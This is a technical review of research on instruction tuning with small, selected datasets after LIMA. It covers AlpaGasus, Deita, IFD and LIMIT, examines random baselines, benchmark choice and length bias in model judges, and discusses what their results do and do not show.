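# After LIMA: AlpaGasus, Deita, LIMIT and the evidence on small, selected instruction sets

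## What did LIMA claim, and what would count as repeating it?

A large language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Pretraining alone does not produce a good assistant, so developers train the model further on pairs of instructions and responses, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how many pairs this takes. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) described a field that had swung within a year between tuning on as much data as possible and tuning only on a small, high-quality set. Its example of the large-data approach was FLANv2, a collection of more than 15 million examples. Its example of the small-data approach was LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", a model from a group mostly at Meta AI. Zhou, Liu and colleagues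 (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned the model on 1,000 examples and found that it could compete with models trained on far more data.

Most of the work that followed did not write new examples. It picked them out of collections that already existed, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, set out the problem formally. There is a pool $X$ of instruction-response pairs, a budget $m$, which is the number of pairs one may take, and a selection strategy $\pi$, which returns a subset $S_\pi^{(m)}$. Write $Q$ for how well a model performs after training on that subset. The best strategy is then

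$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; Q\left(S_\pi^{(m)}\right).$$

Much depends on $Q$, which researchers measure in two quite different ways. One is to test the model on a benchmark with fixed answers, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) or BBH (reasoning problems). The other is to let the model write free-form answers and have a person or a model judge assess them. A model judge is a strong language model, such as GPT-4, that grades an answer or picks the better of two. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Two judged tests are common in this literature. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions on which the judge gives marks from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval reports how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

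Model judges are decent substitutes for people, but they are less reliable when the two models being compared perform similarly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while the humans agreed with each other in 81%. GPT-4's agreement with humans ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when one was much better. Two models that share a base and differ only in which subset of a pool they were trained on will often be closely matched.

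### LIMA's data and tests

The base model was LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter pretrained model. Of the 1,000 training examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. The authors wrote the other 200. They wanted varied prompts, with responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

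LIMA used several methods to select its "carefully curated" examples. For Stack Exchange, automatic rules took high-scoring questions, kept the top answer if it scored at least 10, and dropped answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, used the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, LIMA sampled a category and then an article within it. It picked the Reddit examples by hand because the most upvoted replies there tend to be jokes. Rules therefore supplied 600 of the 1,000 examples, though people chose the sites and wrote the rules.

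Training ran for up to 15 passes over the data. Zhou and colleagues noticed that perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, got worse while the answers got better, so they chose the final version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, using 50 development prompts. Anyone trying to reproduce LIMA has to decide which version of the model to keep, as well as find the data.

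In the main test, crowd workers saw a prompt and two answers, one from LIMA, and said which was better or that neither was. Of the 300 prompts, 70 came from Reddit and 230 from a second group of the paper's authors, separate from the group that wrote training prompts. The two groups had been in contact, and Zhou and colleagues admit that this left some shared assumptions in the training and test prompts. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-4 as judge. The models compared with LIMA included DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA base model as LIMA's but tuned on Stanford's 52,000-example Alpaca data.

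| Opponent | Human judges: LIMA wins / ties / loses | GPT-4 as judge: LIMA wins / ties / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% / 21% / 26% | 64% / 19% / 17% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% / 21% / 35% | 54% / 23% / 23% |
| Bard | 33% / 25% / 42% | 27% / 26% / 47% |
| Claude | 24% / 22% / 54% | 14% / 23% / 63% |
| GPT-4 | 18% / 25% / 57% | 19% / 15% / 66% |

LIMA's best-known result is that its answers were as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure combines wins (18%) with ties (25%), and LIMA lost the remaining 57%. This is still remarkable for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but it is not parity. LIMA clearly beat Alpaca 65B and DaVinci003, and the human and machine judges agreed on the winner of all five match-ups.

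LIMA also reports its authors' own ratings of 50 of the model's answers: 50% excellent, 38% a pass and 12% a fail. The model was weaker in conversation because its training set contained no dialogues, and in 6 of 10 test chats it lost track within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues and retraining raised the share of excellent turns from 45.2% to 76.1%. This is good evidence that a small amount of data can have a large effect, and it suggests that the choice of data matters a good deal.

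All of these tests used free-form answers. Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark with fixed answers, so the paper leaves open whether a model trained on 1,000 examples would score as well as one trained on 50,000 on a benchmark like MMLU.

To find out why so few examples worked, LIMA ran ablations, experiments that vary one ingredient at a time. These used the smaller 7B LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. The starting size was 2,000 examples, because training the 7B model on 1,000 was possible but less stable.

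- For quality, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 unfiltered ones. Zhou and colleagues got 3.83 with the filters and 3.33 without.
- For diversity, they compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The wikiHow model scored 3.49.
- For quantity, they drew larger and larger samples from filtered Stack Exchange, from 2,000 up to 32,000. The score stayed roughly flat.

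None of these experiments cleanly isolates the factor it is named for. Zhou and colleagues concede that Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than diversity. The quality filter removed short answers as well as bad ones, so length could explain some of the half-point difference. The quantity experiment only added more of the same kind of data, so a larger and more varied set might still do better. Zhou and colleagues draw much the same lesson from it, that results improve with diversity at high quality and not with size alone.

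They explain all this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make this hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest program that, given access to the pretrained model, reaches a chosen score on a task.

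### Three claims inside "quality over quantity"

LIMA usually gets summed up in a phrase. For Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*, it indicates that quality matters more than quantity. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) files it under "less is more", together with automatic filters that discard most of a data set, as evidence that small curated sets "can rival or exceed" large ones. But rivalling and exceeding are different results, and they take different experiments to establish. At least three claims are in play:

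1. A small set is enough. A model tuned on it does about as well as models tuned on much more.
2. Discarding data improves the model. Training on a subset beats training on the whole pool that the subset came from.
3. Careful choice beats chance. The selected subset beats a random subset of the same size.

In the notation above, and taking the whole pool as the yardstick for "enough", these are $Q(S) \approx Q(X)$, then $Q(S) > Q(X)$, and finally $Q(S_\pi^{(m)}) > Q(R^{(m)})$, where $R^{(m)}$ is a random draw of $m$ examples. The follow-up papers do not all start from the same one. The formula from Liu and colleagues fixes the budget and asks for the best way to spend it, which is a question about choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, state their goal as finding a subset that yields a better model than the full data does, which is a question about discarding. (Both papers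 do include random baselines.)

Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose a pool holds 50,000 examples, a method selects 1,000 of them, and a judge marks the resulting models out of 10. Here are three ways it could turn out:

| Training set | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool (50,000) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Selected (1,000) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Random (1,000) | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

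In cases A and B the top two rows are identical. A study that stops after those two rows can fairly report that 1,000 examples were enough, since 2% of the data gave nearly the same score, but it can't show whether the selection method helped. In case A a random draw would have done as well, while in case B the score depended on the selection. In case C the selected subset beats the full pool, but the random subset beats it by the same margin, so the gain must come from something other than the selection, perhaps training settings that happen to suit small sets.

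LIMA gives strong support to the claim that a small set is enough, at least for free-form answers from a 65B model. Its evidence for discarding data is thin. LIMA did beat Alpaca 65B, but its 1,000 examples are not a subset of Alpaca's 52,000. They come from different writers and are long, averaging about 685 tokens (word pieces) per answer. Alpaca's answers tend to be short because the OpenAI model that wrote its training data gave short answers, as Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) noted in *Alpaca*, their announcement of the model. LIMA's flat performance from 2,000 to 32,000 examples is also weak evidence for discarding data, since it shows that the extra examples were useless but not that they did harm.

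LIMA's closest test of careful selection compared filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange data of equal size, and filtering raised the score by half a point. This is evidence for selection, but it comes from a 7B model, one website and one machine judge. Zhou and colleagues did not train the 65B model on 1,000 randomly drawn examples. The superficial alignment hypothesis is not evidence that careful selection matters, and if anything it suggests the opposite. If a model needs only a consistent format, many different small sets should provide it, including some chosen without much care.

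What counts as repeating LIMA depends on which claim is being tested. Showing that a small set is enough requires a comparison with a model trained well on far more data. Showing that discarding data helps also requires both models to use the same base model and data pool, with training settings that are fair to both set sizes. Showing that the choice of examples matters requires a random baseline, preferably with several draws, because a gap of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench could easily be luck.

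### Why the follow-ups automated the choice

LIMA's method was hard to reuse. Zhou and colleagues say its main limitation is that building such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is difficult to scale up. Wang and colleagues add that manual selection introduces the selector's biases. Anyone who wanted a similar model for another language or subject would have had to start over.

Meanwhile, cheap data was plentiful. In March 2023, Taori and colleagues built Alpaca by showing text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, examples from a set of 175 human-written instruction-output pairs and prompting it to produce more. The whole collection cost under $500. Their datasheet, *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, lists 52,002 examples, all with different instructions, and notes that some instructions may not make sense and so have no good response. Many of the responses were also poor, and volunteers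 started a project called AlpacaDataCleaned to fix the errors, using what *Donkii* (2023) describes as a mixture of manual and rule-based correction.

Chen and colleagues started from the view that wrong or irrelevant answers mislead the model being trained. They considered paying people to find these answers slow, and also unreliable because people can miss the mistakes in a strong model's eloquent answers. They had another language model do the grading instead.

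This changed the experiment as well as the cost. Zhou's group collected good examples wherever they could find them, whereas a selection method can only choose from an existing pool. Having a fixed pool makes comparisons much cleaner, because the full pool and a random sample from it can both serve as controls. It also limits what selection can achieve, because a scoring method can only choose among the answers that text-davinci-003 wrote.

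## How do AlpaGasus and Deita choose examples, and what did they gain?

AlpaGasus, from Chen and colleagues, is the simplest of the automatic methods. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of the response in each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5, then explain the rating. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored 4.5 or more, about 18% of the pool, and fine-tuned LLaMA on them with Alpaca's own training script and settings.

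Some of the examples AlpaGasus removed were plainly useless. In one, the instruction was to design a company logo and the response was a placeholder meaning "no output", which ChatGPT rated 2.0. But ChatGPT also made mistakes. It gave 2.0 to a response that sorted a banana under vegetables, wrongly explaining that the response had called the banana an animal.

Near the cut-off of 4.5, the ratings had less to do with accuracy than the prompt suggests. ChatGPT gave 4.0 to a comparison of commercial and investment banks because it could have used more specific examples, but gave 4.5 to a list of non-alcoholic drinks that named milkshakes twice. It rated in half points, and a cut-off of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 examples. About 30,000 must therefore have scored exactly 4.0, and excluding them was the biggest decision in the method.

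GPT-4 then compared AlpaGasus with two other models on 730 prompts from four test sets. It judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because model judges tend to favour an answer for its position. AlpaGasus beat a model trained on the full Alpaca data on all four sets, at both 7B and 13B. It also clearly beat the random baseline at both sizes.

Three people compared the 13B AlpaGasus with the 13B Alpaca on 160 prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Nearly two wins for every loss is hard to attribute to chance. But nobody ran a human comparison with the random baseline, so the result supports discarding data, but not ChatGPT's choice of what to discard.

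The benchmarks with fixed answers do include the random baseline. DROP tests reading comprehension and HumanEval tests coding.

| Benchmark | Model size | Selected 9k | Random 9k | Full 52k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 38.78 | 36.93 | 40.86 |
| MMLU | 13B | 46.12 | 44.98 | 47.89 |
| BBH | 7B | 33.76 | 31.89 | 33.01 |
| BBH | 13B | 38.92 | 38.60 | 38.67 |
| DROP | 7B | 26.03 | 25.88 | 25.87 |
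| DROP | 13B | 34.40 | 33.40 | 33.84 |
| HumanEval | 7B | 12.20 | 11.59 | 11.69 |
| HumanEval | 13B | 15.86 | 15.24 | 15.74 |

The selected set beat the random one in all eight comparisons, which is good evidence that ChatGPT's ratings carry some information. Most of the margins are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 12.20 against 11.59 is a difference of one problem. Against the full data, the selected set won six of eight comparisons, all by less than a point, and lost about two points on MMLU at both model sizes. Either the discarded examples were useful for academic questions, or the extra training was. (All the models made the same number of passes over their data, so the full set meant more than five times as many training steps.)

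More good data kept helping. When Chen and colleagues drew random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 from their 9,229 examples, the full set did best on all four test sets, and about 6,000 examples were enough to match Alpaca. This appears to conflict with LIMA, where results stayed flat from 2,000 to 32,000 examples, though in Chen's experiment, too, larger sets meant more training steps.

The AlpaGasus paper also argues that the filter hurt coding. On one test set, the 7B AlpaGasus matched or beat Alpaca on 22 of 29 skills but had no advantage on the other seven, which included code generation. A search for the names of programming languages found 718 examples in the pool, of which the filter kept only 85. It removed 88% of the coding data, compared with 82% of all data. The filter may have hurt coding, but the evidence is thin. A filter that ignored subject would have kept about 127 of the 718,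 only about 40 more, and AlpaGasus did slightly better than Alpaca on HumanEval.

The same filter worked on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people. A model trained on 2,996 selected examples beat one trained on the full set in GPT-4's judgement, and beat one trained on a random set of equal size on all four benchmarks. The filter helped less on a version of the Alpaca data with responses by GPT-4, where the answers were better to begin with. The model trained on the selected quarter was ahead on two of the four test sets and roughly comparable overall.

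### How Deita scores and filters

AlpaGasus cut the training time of the 7B model from 80 minutes to 14, and the cost from about $27 to $5, before counting 52,002 ChatGPT ratings. Those ratings become a problem as pools grow. Liu and colleagues had a pool of 300,000 examples and rated only 50,000 of them with ChatGPT to save money. Their own method, Deita, uses ChatGPT on a small sample and trains cheaper models to imitate its scores. It works as follows:

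1. Take 2,000 seed examples from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction five times, making it harder each time, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. It also rewrites each response five times to make it more helpful, detailed or creative.
2. Show ChatGPT all six versions (the original and five rewrites) in one prompt, and have it rank and score them.
3. Train two small scorers, both based on LLaMA 7B, on these scores. One predicts complexity from the instruction, and the other predicts quality from the instruction and response together.
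4. Run the scorers over the whole pool, multiply each example's complexity score by its quality score, and sort from highest to lowest.
5. Go down the list and take each example unless it is too similar to one already taken. Stop when the budget runs out.

Ranking the versions together spreads out their scores. ChatGPT gave four versions of a request to review a pizzeria 4, 8, 8 and 8 out of 10 when it scored them one at a time, and 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale when it saw them side by side.

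The design probably favours long examples. The scorers rate each turn of a conversation and add up the scores, so a long exchange of middling quality can outrank a single excellent answer. The quality rankings may also favour length. In one published case, the instruction is to give the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. All four versions of the response give much the same title, and the longest has the top score.

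Here is the selection step applied to four invented examples, of which it can keep at most two. Similarity means the cosine similarity between two examples' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each text. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

| Example | Complexity | Quality | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plan a week of meals for a diabetic on $50 | 5 | 4 | 20 | Taken |
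| B. Plan seven days of diabetic meals for $50 | 5 | 3.8 | 19 | Skipped (similarity to A is 0.97) |
| C. Explain why ice floats and what this does to lakes | 3 | 5 | 15 | Taken (similarity to A is 0.45) |
| D. Name a fruit | 1 | 4 | 4 | Never reached |

Liu and colleagues printed a different rule, which admits an example if its *distance* from the nearest selected example is below 0.9. Cosine distance is one minus similarity, so this rule would admit B, at a distance of 0.03, and even an exact copy of A. It would reject only the most unusual examples, which is the opposite of its purpose. Most likely, "distance" should read "similarity", and that reading gives the outcomes in the table.

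The project page for Deita's released code (2023) does not settle this, because the default threshold of 0.9 and "cosine" metric it lists fit either reading. Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, a third-party reimplementation, reverses the printed rule and keeps an example only if its distance is at least 0.9. It also measures the distance to the nearest neighbour in the whole pool, not just among the examples already selected. This code would remove A and B because they are too close to each other, and C because it is only 0.55 away from A. Anyone rerunning Deita should check which filter their code uses.

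### What Deita gained

Liu and colleagues built their main pool from the training data of strong open models, including real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They compared Deita with other selection methods, using LLaMA-1-13B as the base model throughout. One of these methods, InsTag, uses a language model to label the requests in each instruction and treats examples with more labels as more complex.

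| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deita | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.08% |
| InsTag | 6,000 | 6.09 | 72.80% |
| Random | 6,000 | 5.84 | 73.91% |
| AlpaGasus-style scoring | 6,000 | 5.61 | 71.21% |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 4.29 | 41.98% |

With 10,000 examples and newer base models, Deita's lead over random selection was larger: 6.79 against 5.78 on LLaMA-2-13B, and 7.32 against 5.89 on Mistral-7B. Those random baselines look suspiciously weak, since random selection had scored 6.03 on the older LLaMA-1-13B. Deita also reports only one score for each baseline, with no indication of how much another random draw would change it.

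On four benchmarks with fixed answers, Deita's 10,000 examples averaged 64.27 on LLaMA-1-13B, against 60.14 for random selection. Four-fifths of that gap comes from MMLU, where Deita scored 60.60 and random selection 47.35. On LLaMA-2-13B the two scored almost the same on MMLU (55.33 and 55.22), so the 60.60 may well be a fluke. LIMA's 1,000 examples did poorly on MT-Bench but averaged 59.82 on the four benchmarks, almost the same as 10,000 random ones.

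In a small human evaluation, four researchers, colleagues of the Deita team, judged answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. Deita won 34, tied 43 and lost 23 against a model trained on randomly selected examples. Liu and colleagues call this a significant advantage, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Deita's 12 wins, 77 ties and 11 losses against Vicuna, a model trained on 125,000 examples, are better support for the claim that a small set is enough.

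Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples Deita selected. With 3,000 examples, Deita matched a model trained on all 300,000, and as they added more, its score rose and then fell. They concluded that even a good pool contains only a limited amount of really useful data. In AlpaGasus, more data kept helping, but the two results are compatible. Chen's group was adding examples that had all passed the same cut-off, whereas Deita adds lower-scoring examples each time the selection grows.

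### How much did the larger pool help?

Deita's win over AlpaGasus-style scoring was not a fair fight. Deita chose its 6,000 examples from the full 300,000, while the AlpaGasus-style method chose from the 50,000 that ChatGPT had rated. Liu and colleagues did test their scorers separately on 50,000 examples, and they repeated the tests on a weaker pool of 100,000 that was about half Alpaca data. These are the MT-Bench scores:

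| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT accuracy ratings, from 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Deita quality scorer, from 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Deita complexity scorer, from 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Deita quality scorer, from the full pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Deita complexity scorer, from the full pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |

When the choice was limited to 50,000 examples of the better data, the quality scorer only tied with random selection and the complexity scorer did slightly worse. One plausible reason is that choosing 6,000 examples from 50,000 takes the top 12%, while choosing them from 300,000 takes the top 2%, and the scores may only be useful for finding the very best examples. Noise could also explain some of the difference. Compared like for like, Deita's quality scorer beat ChatGPT's ratings by 5.85 to 5.61, a much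 smaller gap than 6.46 to 5.61. Liu and colleagues gave no 50,000-example result for the complete method, which uses both scores and the similarity filter.

On the weaker data, Deita's scorers beat random selection even with 50,000 examples to choose from, which makes sense because there are more bad examples to avoid. But choosing the longest responses in the full weaker pool scored 5.65, almost the same as the quality scorer. Selecting by ChatGPT ratings did worse than random selection here, although AlpaGasus had found the ratings helpful on Alpaca alone.

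The comparison with LIMA is even less informative about selection. LIMA's set is a sixth the size of Deita's and consists almost entirely of single exchanges, whereas MT-Bench includes follow-up questions and Deita's pool contains many multi-turn conversations. Testing whether Deita selects better than LIMA did would require, at a minimum, a Deita set of 1,000 examples.

### Selection without a chatbot's ratings

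Other researchers avoided chatbot ratings altogether. Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, defined the quality of a data set by its results: fine-tune a model on it, then measure the model's loss (its average prediction error) on a fixed set of good answers. Doing this for every possible subset would be hopeless, so they looked for a formula to predict the loss. They made 129 random mixtures of 1,000 examples from Alpaca, Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Open Assistant, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on each. They then fitted a linear rule to the results:

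$$\log L \propto 0.0274 - 0.0078\,\mathrm{Rew} + 0.4421\,\mathrm{Und} - 0.3212\,\mathrm{Nat} - 0.1520\,\mathrm{Coh} + \epsilon$$

Rew is the score from a reward model, a small model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The other three are automatic scores for how understandable, natural and coherent the response is. Lower loss is better, so according to the rule, more understandable responses make training data worse. But the other three scores come from the same evaluation model and probably overlap a good deal, in which case the individual weights don't mean much.

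From a pool of 100,000 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in OpenOrca, the 1,000 examples that the rule ranked highest gave a loss of 0.711 on MT-Bench questions, against 0.746 for a random 1,000. On Dolly, the rule helped on MT-Bench (0.796 against 0.822) but not on the other test set (1.043 against 1.041). Cao and colleagues also found that loss fell, rose and fell again as they added data, so they used a search algorithm to find the best size. The search selected 2,532 examples, which gave a loss of 0.699. But it minimised loss on those same MT-Bench questions, and they ran no such search for the random baseline. The "good answers" also came from GPT-4, so a low loss mostly shows that a model predicts GPT-4's wording well.

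Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, took their score from the model they were about to train. Their Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) score measures how much an instruction $Q$ helps the model to predict the response $A$:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

$L(A \mid Q)$ is the model's average loss per word on the response when it has the instruction, and $L(A)$ is the same without the instruction. The loss on a word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a response has two words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 with the instruction but 1/4 and 1/8 without it. The average losses are 1.04 and 1.73, so the IFD score is 1.04/1.73 = 0.60. Some later work, such as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), uses a ratio of perplexities (the exponentials of these losses), which would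 give 0.50 here. Both versions equal 1 when the two losses are equal, but they can rank examples differently.

A score above 1 means the instruction made the response harder to predict. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the instruction and response didn't match, and discarded those examples. They kept the highest-scoring examples from the rest, where the instruction had helped least. Before scoring, they briefly trained the model on 1,000 varied examples so that it could follow instructions. The method tends to pick open-ended tasks, such as writing stories or explaining concepts, and to leave out mechanical ones, such as editing a sentence.

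LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the official Alpaca model in 49 of 100 human comparisons, tied in 25 and lost 26. With ChatGPT as judge, models trained on random 5%, 10% and 15% subsets all did worse than the model trained on the full data. But as with AlpaGasus, the MMLU score fell, from 41.73 with the full data to 36.51 with the top 5%.

*T-SHIRT* (2025), a later selection method, calls IFD well established, but IFD did badly in one of Deita's tests. Liu and colleagues found that it roughly tied with random selection on their better pool (5.91 against 5.84 on MT-Bench) but scored only 2.46 on the weaker one, where random selection got 4.93. They don't explain the low score. Selecting by perplexity alone scored even lower on that pool, at 1.89, and they found that high-perplexity examples typically had very short responses.

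## Does the result depend on the test, on response length or on training settings?

AlpaGasus and IFD selection both produced models that judges preferred but that lost points on MMLU. In LIMIT, Jha and colleagues tested whether training on LIMA's data had the same effect. They trained MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open models from MosaicML, separately on LIMA's examples, a large instruction set, and a random subset of that set.

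The large set for the 7B model, Instruct-v1, has 59,300 examples taken from Dolly and from people's conversations with Anthropic's models. The large set for the 30B model, Instruct-v3, has 56,200 examples and adds questions about long passages, maths problems and database problems. Answers in both sets tend to be shorter than a paragraph, while LIMA's are several paragraphs long.

The benchmarks with fixed answers came from MosaicML's Eval Gauntlet, a suite of 34 tests. It rescales each score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score earns 1. On a four-choice test, for example, 30% correct becomes (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07. These are the averages:

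| Training data | MPT-7B | MPT-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| LIMA (1,000) | 0.341 | 0.439 |
| Random subset (5,000 at 7B, 1,000 at 30B) | 0.356 | 0.466 |
| Random subset plus LIMA | 0.349 | 0.452 |
| Full large set | 0.360 | 0.461 |

The random subsets roughly matched the full sets, and LIMA's examples did worse. But tuning hardly changes these scores. Training on all 59,300 examples raised the 7B model's average by less than 0.03, so a small set could match the full set with little improvement. The averages also don't show a loss on MMLU, where the 30B model scored 50.2 with the full set and 48.1 with the random 1,000 examples, slightly below the untuned model's 48.3.

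At 30B, LIMA's whole deficit comes from reading comprehension, where it scored 0.456 and the full set scored 0.602. LIMA was slightly ahead on the average of the other four categories. Instruct-v3 contains many reading-comprehension exercises, so the gap seems to come from training on tasks similar to the test, and it is weak evidence about the quality of LIMA's examples.

The order reversed when GPT-4 judged the answers. Jha and colleagues had the models answer LIMA's 300 test prompts three times each, and GPT-4 picked the better answer in each pair. The table gives the share of comparisons that the LIMA-trained model won.

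| LIMA-trained model against | MPT-7B | MPT-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 59.1% | 79.5% |
| Full large set | 54.7% | 60.7% |
| Random subset plus LIMA | 34.9% | 53.3% |

LIMA's test prompts resemble its training prompts, which could have given LIMA-trained models an advantage. So Jha and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 prompts from Instruct-v3's test set, and GPT-4 still preferred them to models trained on Instruct data alone.

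These results are decent support for the claim that a small set is enough. A thousand examples did as well as the full 56,200 on most of the benchmarks, and a different thousand did better than the full set according to the judge. But whether 1,000 random examples are enough depends on the test. The same random 1,000 that matched the full set on the Gauntlet won 20.5% of comparisons against LIMA, while the full set won 39.3%.

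LIMIT provides no evidence that careful selection improves results. The subsets that did well on the benchmarks were chosen at random, and LIMA's examples differ from the Instruct data in source, format and length as well as in how carefully they were curated. Jha and colleagues did not compare LIMA with a random sample from its own sources.

LIMIT's description of the mixtures as performing well on both kinds of test is a little generous. On the Gauntlet, the mixtures scored about halfway between LIMA and the full sets, and below the random subsets alone. With GPT-4 as judge, the mixture beat LIMA alone 65.1% of the time at 7B but only 46.7% at 30B, which is close to an even split.

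The large win at 7B may also be partly due to extra training. Jha and colleagues kept whichever version of each model scored best on the Gauntlet. For the 7B model trained on LIMA's data, this was the version after four passes, or about 83 updates, and the learning rate (the size of each update) was still warming up for the first 50. The model trained on the mixture got about 500 updates. The Gauntlet scores also come from the same tests that Jha and colleagues used to choose the versions.

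Jha and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained each model only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Their judging prompt did not allow ties. They noticed that the LIMA-trained models wrote longer answers with more bullet points. They conceded that GPT-4 might rate answers higher just for being verbose, but did not analyse answer length.

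The choice of test can also change which selection method looks better. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that IFD beat Deita on AlpacaEval 2.0, while Deita beat IFD on BBH.

### Do judges just reward length?

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested a very simple selection rule, which was to take the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They trained Llama-2-7B separately on these, on LIMA's examples, and on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated highest, as in AlpaGasus. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 1,030 prompts from five test sets, judging each pair in both orders.

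The longest responses beat LIMA's set, with 46.3% wins and 28.3% losses, and they also beat the AlpaGasus set. Yet ChatGPT had given most of them only 3.5, well below AlpaGasus's cut-off of 4.5. A second judge, Google's PaLM-2, also preferred the model trained on the longest responses. (Deita's experiments had hinted at something similar, since choosing by length nearly matched its quality scorer on the weaker pool.)

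Zhao and colleagues also compared models trained on the longest 1,000 Alpaca examples and on a random 1,000. With PaLM-2 as judge, the model trained on the longest examples won 72.1% of comparisons and lost 9.9%. When both sets came from Evol-Instruct, a pool of 70,000 examples that ChatGPT had made more complex, the margin was only 39.7% to 31.2%. Selecting by length may help less when the pool is better to begin with.

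A model trained on long responses may write long answers, and judges may favor those answers for their length. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tests the second possibility by padding 23 answers that contain a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased copy was placed before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-4 failed much less often than GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

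It is harder to measure this bias in ordinary answers, because better models often write more. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) shows that in MT-Bench's published judgements, longer answers tended to win with human experts as well as with GPT-4. The evidence on newer judges is mixed:

- *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini and Llama judges favoured longer answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.
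- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench. The largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini.
- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human raters and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than the humans did. When the humans called a tie and the judge did not, judges picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

The last two papers found the same judge especially biased but differed widely on how much the bias matters, so the answer must depend a lot on how one measures it.

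AlpacaEval now has a correction for length. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that a statistical model predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length between the two answers. The win rate can then be estimated with the effect of length removed. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. But in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was instructed to make its answers.

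Zhao and colleagues took the worry seriously and offered several replies:

- The models trained on LIMA and on the longest responses wrote answers of similar length on the 1,030 prompts, even though LIMA's training examples were more than twice as long.
- They stopped the models trained on the full Alpaca data and on the AlpaGasus set from ending an answer before the 150th token. The judges still preferred the model trained on the longest responses.
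- With Mistral-7B, they used prompts to even out the lengths. For example, the full-Alpaca model averaged 197 tokens and the longest-response model 184, and the judges again preferred the latter.
- They collected 425 human preferences on 100 prompts, telling people to ignore length. The longest-response model won 71.0% of the time against the full-Alpaca model.

The human result is the most convincing of these. The 150-token rule is the least convincing, because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer will probably add filler. Together, they make it unlikely that length bias explains the whole win over the full Alpaca data.

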